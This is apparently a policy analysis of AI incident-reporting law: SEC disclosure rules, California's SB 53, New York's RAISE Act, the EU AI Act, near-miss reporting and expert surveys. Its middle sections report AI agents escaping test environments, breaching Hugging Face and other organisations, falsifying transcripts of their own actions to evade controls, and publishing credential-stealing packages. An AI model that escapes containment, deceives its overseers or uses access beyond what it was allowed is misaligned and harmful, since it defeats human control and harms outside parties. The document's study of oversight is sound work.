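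Reported releases dropped sharply over the following years, and supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as their best example. Critics doubt how much of the drop was real. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method can lower the reported figure even when actual releases haven't changed. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings.

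A company whose share price has just fallen has a reason to pollute less, but also to underreport its pollution. Researchers could check the inventory's figures by measuring the air, but there is no equivalent check for incidents inside an AI company.

### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule may be the closest thing large American companies have to a public AI incident law. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to disclose "material" cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. Courts treat an incident as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects.

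Vaquill AI's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* explains that a company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after it decides the incident is material. This period therefore starts later than it would if it ran from discovery. Companies must not delay the decision unreasonably, but they may need weeks to learn how much an attacker took.

The new item has produced few filings. Between December 2023 and early 2025, 54 companies filed 80 Form 8-Ks about cyber incidents, but only 26 used Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. Companies can announce other incidents voluntarily under a general heading.

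Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, think the rule, combined with strong enforcement, seems to have worked. They write that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and appear to spend more on security. This evidence is weaker than the mine study's because they do not compare these companies with similar ones that the rule doesn't cover.

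In April 2026 five trade groups representing banks and securities firms asked the SEC to drop both Item 1.05 and Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks. In their joint letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the groups argue that the details in Item 106 disclosures help attackers and would be better shared confidentially with regulators. They also say that companies' descriptions have become so alike that investors learn little from them, partly because companies adopt procedures that match what their competitors disclose. If so, Item 106 is changing what companies do, though the groups doubt that the changes always improve security.

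Some officials object to disclosure rules because the rules change what companies do. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, wants to simplify Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. When the SEC proposed repealing its climate disclosure rules in May 2026, it said that disclosure duties should avoid dictating how companies behave, according to the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* (2026). People who want safer AI want publicity to change companies' behaviour, so the SEC may be an awkward choice to oversee AI incident disclosure.

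The cyber rule nevertheless appears to have survived so far. Equibles' *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*, published by a financial data company on 1 December 2026, studies filings under Item 1.05. The SEC's latest large cut to disclosure, proposed in November, concerns executive and director pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

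### A proposal for an AI version

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a similar item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. A company would have to file when an AI failure meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They would also require each company to report annually on how it uses and oversees AI.

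To show that investors lack this information, the study examined 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model, GPT-5 nano, sorted the filings that had enough readable text, classing 4,952 (about two-thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most filings concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up.

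These figures are suggestive, but companies use Form 8-K to announce contracts and earnings, so we would expect most of the news to be good even if no company hid anything. A better test would start with known AI failures at listed companies and check how many appeared in a filing.

An investor-based test would also miss many of the events that worry safety researchers, because investors may lose nothing from an incident that harms or endangers other people, particularly if nobody sues. The false murder tip and the visa applications would probably not count as material even if Anthropic were listed, because neither seems to have cost it much. Near misses would seldom qualify. Strauss and colleagues still see an advantage in basing their test on real business effects instead of technical thresholds.

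OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so the new item would not have covered either company. The proposal therefore includes reversing parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the number of shareholders of record a company could have before it had to register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Only Congress can amend the act. The rest of the plan also faces resistance. According to the trade groups' letter, SEC chair Paul Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks.

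### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the best-known case against disclosure laws in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, the company supplies it, and the recipient reads it, understands it and uses it to make a better decision. If each of these five steps succeeded a hypothetical 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

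In practice, they say, the last steps fail most often. People sign mortgage papers, medical consent forms and website terms without reading them, because the documents are long and hard to follow and there are too many of them. Each new disclosure takes attention away from the others. Romanosky and colleagues cite a similar warning from Cate that people may stop paying attention to data breach notices if they receive too many.

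The criticism is aimed mainly at disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. AI incident reports would go mostly to regulators, engineers, journalists and investors, many of whom read such reports for work. The mine study supports this distinction, because injuries fell without miners or their families having to read a financial report. Even ordinary consumers sometimes respond when the information is simple. A study by Mathios, also cited by Romanosky and colleagues, found that after nutrition labels became compulsory, the fattiest salad dressings lost more market share than lighter ones.

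But experts have limited attention too. Mine violations had been on a public website for a decade, and moving them into financial reports still had an effect, which suggests that many professional investors had never looked at the site. Experts also cannot learn from an incident that the law did not cover or the company did not report. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is much stronger against a long AI safety notice for consumers than against incident reporting, but a badly designed reporting duty could still fail for some of the reasons they give.

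### What confidential AI incident reports give up

Some AI laws keep incident reports confidential. This removes most of the pressure on firms that these studies measured, so the agency has to apply pressure itself.

The biggest loss from keeping incidents confidential is probably the effect on other companies. In Johnson's study, workplaces that OSHA had neither inspected nor named improved because their managers had seen a neighbour named. An AI agency could confidentially warn other developers about a fault, as NASA does with aviation hazards. The warning would tell them what to fix, but it would not make them as afraid of appearing in the news.

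Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from correcting the record, so a regulator may have only the developer's version of an incident. If the developer publishes its account, the people affected can point out what it left out, and researchers can check whether the claimed fix works.

If an agency published incident reports without company names, engineers could learn from the technical details, but customers and investors would not know which company to avoid. The agency could instead keep the full report confidential and publish a short notice naming the company, the product and the harm. Attackers would gain little from such a notice, and it would still put the company's reputation at risk.

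## What must AI developers report today, and do near misses count?

At the end of 2026, developers of the most capable AI models must report certain incidents to California and the European Union, and New York's reporting requirement starts on 1 January 2027. Most of these requirements apply only after serious harm. None of the main laws requires developers to report near misses in general, but some require them to report particular kinds of dangerous behaviour even if nobody was hurt.

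### The main laws compared

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, supports their emphasis on transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois's law closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, KPMG reports.

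The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI and others, explains how companies can meet the Article 55 duty. Freshfields points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55, so a company subject to both has to follow two sets of instructions.

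China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover companies and public bodies that run computer networks, and were not written for AI. They could require a report if an AI model disrupted a network, but not if it gave dangerous medical advice.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code of practice | China, cyber incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
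| Reporting threshold | A "critical safety incident": mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some deception by a model | Much the same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | A cyber incident rated "relatively major" or worse |
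| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; two for the most disruptive incidents | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; five for a cybersecurity breach | One hour for critical infrastructure; four for most other networks |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A national authority or, for some providers, the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | A sector regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace authority |
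| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Administrative fines | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law |
| Near misses | Not covered, apart from some deception | Not covered, apart from some deception | Not covered | The company judges whether they matter enough | Not covered |
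| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026, but with little practical effect before December 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | November 2025 |

Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the differences between the New York and California laws as modest. The most noticeable difference may be the reporting deadline. A company that discovered an incident at noon on 1 March would have to tell New York by noon on 4 March, but could wait until 16 March to tell California.

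A federal standard could eventually replace both reports. California and New York each let developers comply by following a federal rule or guidance document that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), developers that choose this route in New York must send copies of their federal reports to the state.

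California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, but officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public gets only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The law doesn't authorise officials to send a report to other developers to warn them about a fault, so it has no equivalent of NASA's aviation alerts.

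A California report can also be very short. The developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a "short and plain" description, and must state whether it was using the model internally. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports.

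### How the EU's dates have moved

One of the EU's two reporting duties, Article 73 of the AI Act, applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, moved them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts Article 73 as in force, but Article 73 will have little effect until those requirements begin to apply.

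The Omnibus also made a defined group of providers report to the AI Office in Brussels instead of to national authorities. Reports about a problem that affects several countries may therefore reach the same officials, who have a better chance of connecting them.

The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Their providers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. The specific deadlines come from the code, which is not binding. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the template the Commission has published for these reports, and notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

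### What the US federal government requires

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Older laws cover some incidents. A listed company must tell investors about a material cyber incident, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its products as safe. But if a company finds alarming behaviour in a test and nobody loses data or money, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

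The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026, but this did not fill the gap. The Force cited no statute, so it is hard to see which law a company would have broken by ignoring the demand.

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published a week later ask for much more detail than California does. Hoefer lists what they call for:

- preserving evidence and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed;
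- reconstructing what the agents did and finding the root cause;
- writing a report afterwards;
- strengthening controls before the system resumes work.

The practices also create channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. This makes the practices broader than any of the state laws, but developers face no penalty if they choose not to use the channels.

Congress has considered bills that would add a legal duty to report. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would make companies report AI behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' rules on incident reporting.

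The states also face pressure from the White House, though New York went ahead despite it. Bloomberg Government reports that an executive order on state AI laws calls for federal officials to scrutinise disclosure requirements, and uses the threat of lawsuits and lost funding to discourage states from acting.

### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The breach is a good test of the reporting laws because it was plainly serious and affected another company, but caused no reported injuries.

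California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table applies the law's four categories to the breach.

| Type of critical safety incident | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights | Death or bodily injury as a result | No reported injury |
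| Catastrophic risk | Actual harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury as a result | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

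Only the last category comes close to applying. Herbosch writes that some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions and got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. But OpenAI would have had to report this only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that a developer cannot judge that with confidence.

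Officials seem to disagree about how clear the answer is. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including this one, met the threshold. If state politicians are unsure, a company that doesn't want to report an incident can easily defend not doing so.

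A second obstacle is that SB 53's duty covers only frontier models. LawAI could not tell from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach had used enough computing power to qualify. This gap in coverage will widen as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

California also requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. However, these summaries cover only what the developers chose to assess.

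### What the EU learned about the breach

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. Herbosch doubts that the European law clearly required this, although it looks like a success for the law.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by what an AI system does, and its drafters added the rules for general-purpose models later without changing the definition. Of the harms it lists, only "serious harm to property" could plausibly cover the breach. That phrase seems to mean physical property, so on a literal reading, breaking into a company's computers is not a serious incident.

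The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice tells companies to report breaches their models directly or indirectly caused. Herbosch finds this reading convincing because regulators need to know about such events, but neither document binds companies or courts.

Whether a company must report an incident also depends on which model was involved. The AI Act generally covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. If a similar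 attack involved only unreleased models, a company could argue that it did not have to report it.

OpenAI did not report every incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain why OpenAI reported some incidents but not all, but the company has not made its reasons public.

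The AI Office wanted more information than the report on Hugging Face gave it. In October, it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

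Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as a first test of the law. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) also reported. The EU's power to ask follow-up questions still gives it an advantage over California, where SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a fuller report or a technical investigation.

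### How the public learned, and what OpenAI asked for

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI announced it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). None of these disclosures resulted from California's law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the public learned of the year's incidents only from AI companies, the organisations their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators.

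In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

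OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow, covering only behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" suggests that failed attempts, which are near misses, might count. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the attempts to steal login details through RubyGems. It would not obviously cover Anthropic's visa applications or false police tip, because the models submitted those through ordinary public forms.

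In September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). LawAI notes that the order asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the one at OpenAI.

The resulting recommendations appeared in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that they would expand incident reporting and also introduce state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. A year earlier, reporting was the part of AI regulation that California could agree on. The incidents of 2026 seem to have made stricter rules easier to propose,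 much as the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide did for drug regulation in 1938. But the information that changed politicians' minds came from voluntary disclosures and outside researchers, not from reports under SB 53.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. This change alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, since it caused no reported injuries. But the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents as a category, which would cover incidents like it.

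### Why near misses are hard to write into law

A death or injury gives the company and the regulator a definite event to start from. It is also harder to hide, because the victim, a doctor or the police may know about it. Near misses are harder to identify because they lack such an event. Suppose an agent tries to open a website outside its test environment and a firewall blocks it. This could count as a near miss, because only the firewall prevented an escape, or as normal operation, because the safeguards worked.

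If every blocked attempt counted, the number of reports could be very large. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 cases of agents acting without permission against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a company doing 1,000 similar runs a year would have about 1,900 cases. The real figure could be much lower, since those ten runs may have been unusually likely to provoke this behaviour, but an agency with a small staff would struggle to handle even 190.

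Lawmakers can reduce the number of reports by covering only near misses that matter. In practice, the developer usually decides which ones do, since it sees the event first and understands it best. The EU's code of practice, for example, defines a near miss but asks the company to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Even then, Schwab and colleagues say, the AI Office would hear about a near miss most quickly through an update to the company's safety documents, not an incident report.

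This gives the developer a lot of discretion over whether to disclose its own safety problems. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Gomez and others on "detection asymmetry", in which developers can see the problems and also decide whether to tell anyone. SB 53's category for deceptive models has the same weakness. It does not require harm, but the developer must conclude that its own model has become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

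South Korea's guidance for financial companies, by contrast, asks them to report to the supervisor if they are concerned that an AI incident may occur and may grow into a risk to the wider financial system. They do not first have to decide whether their earlier safety case still holds. But the guidance is voluntary, sets no deadline in days and sets no consequence for failing to report. It also does not cover the developers of the models these companies use.

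Another option is to list observable events and make each one reportable, whether or not anyone was harmed. LawAI proposes this for California, with a list that includes a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and unauthorised access to unreleased model weights. A company can usually establish whether such an event happened without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The federal guidance's "control incident" uses much the same idea.

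A list like this counts many near misses as incidents because it treats the loss of control as the harm. It works less well for failures that nobody thought to include. LawAI therefore also wants developers to report near misses and other events that they believe are important for public safety, public health or national security. This part of the proposal again depends on the developer's opinion, but it only adds to the fixed list. A developer could still avoid reporting a strange event by claiming that it had seemed unimportant.

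### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

The same gap exists outside the United States. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026, leaving out the United States and China because the leading developers are based there. None of the 20 jurisdictions legally required anyone to report near misses. Only two documents, the EU code and the Korean financial guidance, covered harm that had not yet happened, and neither is binding.

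They also looked at whether the ordinary reporting duties would work. They argue that regulators need four things to enforce a duty:

1. somebody to receive the report;
2. an event that triggers it;
3. a deadline;
4. a consequence for not reporting.

Of the 27 provisions found on serious incident reporting, 19 stated no consequence. Only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts that use generative AI. The EU's duty on general-purpose models is not among the three because it requires reporting "without undue delay", which is not a fixed period and makes it hard to say when a company has broken the rule.

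Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although two, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on the companies that provide AI models. Several relied on older reporting systems. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, expects organisations to report some AI-assisted attacks within six hours, through a channel built for cyber incidents. These channels are quick to set up, but an AI failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service may not have to be reported through any of them.

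India's guidelines on AI governance deliberately separate its planned national database of AI incidents from enforcement, so that people can report without fear of punishment. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had made this choice on purpose.

A near-miss duty alone would leave another gap. Every duty in the survey requires a company or public body to report on its own product or activities, but no agency has the job of combining the reports. If models from three developers all failed in the same way, each company might see one minor event, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

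The study is a working paper, and it records what the rules contain, not whether anyone follows them. But a different team reached a similar result with different methods. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

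### Proposals to extend the duties

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief concern what companies should report. The brief recommends that compulsory reporting include near misses, and that it cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change may matter more for now, because the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip all happened while companies were testing models, so a law limited to products on sale would not cover them.

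GovAI's other recommendations are about learning from the reports. They include independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and somebody would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

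GovAI also calls for better ways to trace an agent to the company responsible for it. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have found further incidents that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI. If a victim cannot tell whose agent broke in, the regulator does not know which company to ask for a report. Reliable tracing would also let an agency compare developers' reports with victims' accounts. AI regulators mostly lack a second list of incidents like this to check reports against.

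LawAI's amendments for California overlap with these proposals but are more specific. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The Office of Emergency Services could demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts to help examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into training them. The agency could also add new types of incident by regulation, without new legislation. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by choosing not to look for them.

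These changes would make reporting more useful but less simple. An agency that investigates incidents, examines models and checks repairs needs many of the same specialists as one that audits or licenses developers, though it would use them only after something had gone wrong, not for every model.

### What regulators have received so far

Very little is public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a state portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed and leave out details that could identify a developer or expose its trade secrets. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers,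 removing those details may leave little to publish. New York's reporting duty has not begun, so it has produced no reports.

In the EU, OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face is the clearest known example of a report about a general-purpose model. Anthropic has told the federal government about the visa applications and other incidents, but not under a mandatory reporting system.

Public databases, which rely largely on news stories, have recorded far more incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which logged 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Most of these would not meet the thresholds in the frontier AI laws, and some of the increase may come from greater press attention. Even so, the comparison suggests that others still know more about AI failures than regulators do.

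A shortage of reports is a particular problem for SB 53 because producing evidence is one of its main purposes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by giving officials better information before they decide. The report says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to work out how to sort it. Its authors know the law well but are not entirely detached from it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group behind SB 53's approach and now works at Anthropic.

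AI companies disclosed dozens of cases of losing control of their models in the year that California's January summary would cover. The summary could still list no incidents, even if every company obeyed the law.

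## Where do expert surveys rank mandatory reporting?

Experts in some surveys ranked incident reporting near the top of a list of AI safety measures. A panel in another survey preferred voluntary standards to mandatory ones and ranked mandatory audits near the bottom. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers asked whether a measure would reduce risk if a competent regulator enforced it, while others also asked whether anyone was likely to adopt it.

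### RAND's Delphi study

The panel that preferred voluntary measures consisted of 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy. RAND, a US research institute, surveyed them in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). (Romanosky also led the study of data breach laws and identity theft.) The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. Over three rounds, the panel assessed 11 categories of law and policy that might make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely.

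The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, government restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory safety standards. But the experts weren't very optimistic about any of the 11 categories. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more doubtful that most were feasible.

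RAND's public summary doesn't include a rank for mandatory incident disclosure or scores for individual categories. Mandatory disclosure may have ranked in the middle, or the researchers may have included it in a broader category. The summary therefore doesn't show that the panel rejected mandatory reporting, although strong enthusiasm for it seems unlikely because other compulsory measures ranked low.

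The panel's favourite category, incentives to find and disclose risks, is different from incident reporting. One such incentive is a legal safe harbour for an outside researcher who discovers that a model will help with a cyberattack and tells the developer. A reporting duty applies to the developer, usually after its model has already done something wrong. The panel's choice suggests that the experts wanted more information about AI risks to come out, but it supports encouraging people to disclose it.

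The experts may have become more sceptical between rounds because they learned about obstacles from one another's answers. Political change in the United States may also have influenced them. President Trump took office during the fieldwork and revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI the same day.

A third possibility is that some of the more optimistic experts dropped out. ThinkTankWeekly's unsigned summary, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), lists 16 panelists, which may be the number who finished. If so, a third of the experts dropped out. But the summary also describes nearly all the categories as desirable, which conflicts with RAND's own account, so its figure may be wrong too.

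### A survey that assumed a competent regulator

Incident reporting did much better in a survey from August 2024. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk:

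- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks;
- damage to democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health and safety;
- harmful bias and discrimination.

Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of respondents agreed that incident reporting and security information sharing, which the survey treated as one measure, would be effective. Uuk and colleagues describe this as the highest-rated measure overall. Risk assessments before a model's release came close, at 70% to 86%, as did pre-release audits by outside organisations, at 62% to 87%. The survey had too few respondents for the order of these three to mean much.

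When the experts instead chose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits. More than 40% included incident reporting.

Under the survey's instructions, the experts had to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Their answers therefore don't compare compulsory with voluntary reporting. They also don't reflect most of the problems that reporting systems have had in practice, such as late or missing reports and agencies without enough staff to read the reports they receive.

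An expert could be right that well-run reporting reduces risk, but a real reporting law could reduce it less than they expect if companies under-report. LawAI cites the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not report to the EU, as an example of this problem.

Uuk and colleagues accept that their survey may have overestimated the measures' practical effects. Several respondents told them that the measures' success depended on some very big "ifs". The researchers also warn that agreeing that a measure would work is different from wanting governments to adopt it, since the survey did not fully consider costs.

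The experts' written comments help explain the high score. Several compared incident reporting with successful systems in aviation, and several wanted it to include near misses. They thought it was particularly valuable for security-related risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but some thought it would do less to address bias or harm to democracy. One expert expected reporting to work better for separate, identifiable harms than for harms that build up gradually. Another warned that regulators could receive more information than they could handle.

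### What experts thought AI companies should do

In an earlier survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. The experts, about half of whom worked at those companies, answered in April and May 2023 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

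One statement was that companies should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and to one another, for example through an AI incident database. Of the 51 respondents, 39 strongly agreed, ten somewhat agreed, one strongly disagreed and one did not know. The statement's average score of 1.72 ranked tenth.

These experts agreed with almost everything in the survey, so 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The average statement had 85% agreement, and 49 of the 50 won a majority. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' general wording helped, because people might have objected to more specific proposals. The exact rank also means little, since only 0.18 points separated first place from tenth.

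By comparison, only 73% agreed that companies should notify a government before releasing a powerful model, and 78% agreed that they should register large training runs with one. The table compares the average scores of people who worked at AI companies with those of respondents from universities and civil society.

| Statement | AI company staff | Universities and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses | 1.71 | 1.68 |
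| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Company staff supported incident reporting as much as outsiders did, but were less supportive of telling the government their plans in advance. The groups were small, and the differences for individual statements were not statistically significant. Still, the pattern fits the argument that incident reporting is easier to agree on than rules that could lead a government to delay or stop a release.

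The survey did not specify whether reporting should be compulsory, so an expert who wanted a law with heavy fines and one who wanted companies to send occasional reports to a public database could both have strongly agreed. Schuett and colleagues hoped companies would follow good practices voluntarily and regulators would also use the results.

### Measures that experts wanted but did not expect

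A European study shows how much experts' views of what is desirable can differ from their own views of what is likely. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. They used a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out a range of opinions rather than a consensus. Twenty-two experts responded in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 taking part in both. Unlike in a standard Delphi study, newcomers could join for the second round, and the researchers gave the panel only general findings from the first.

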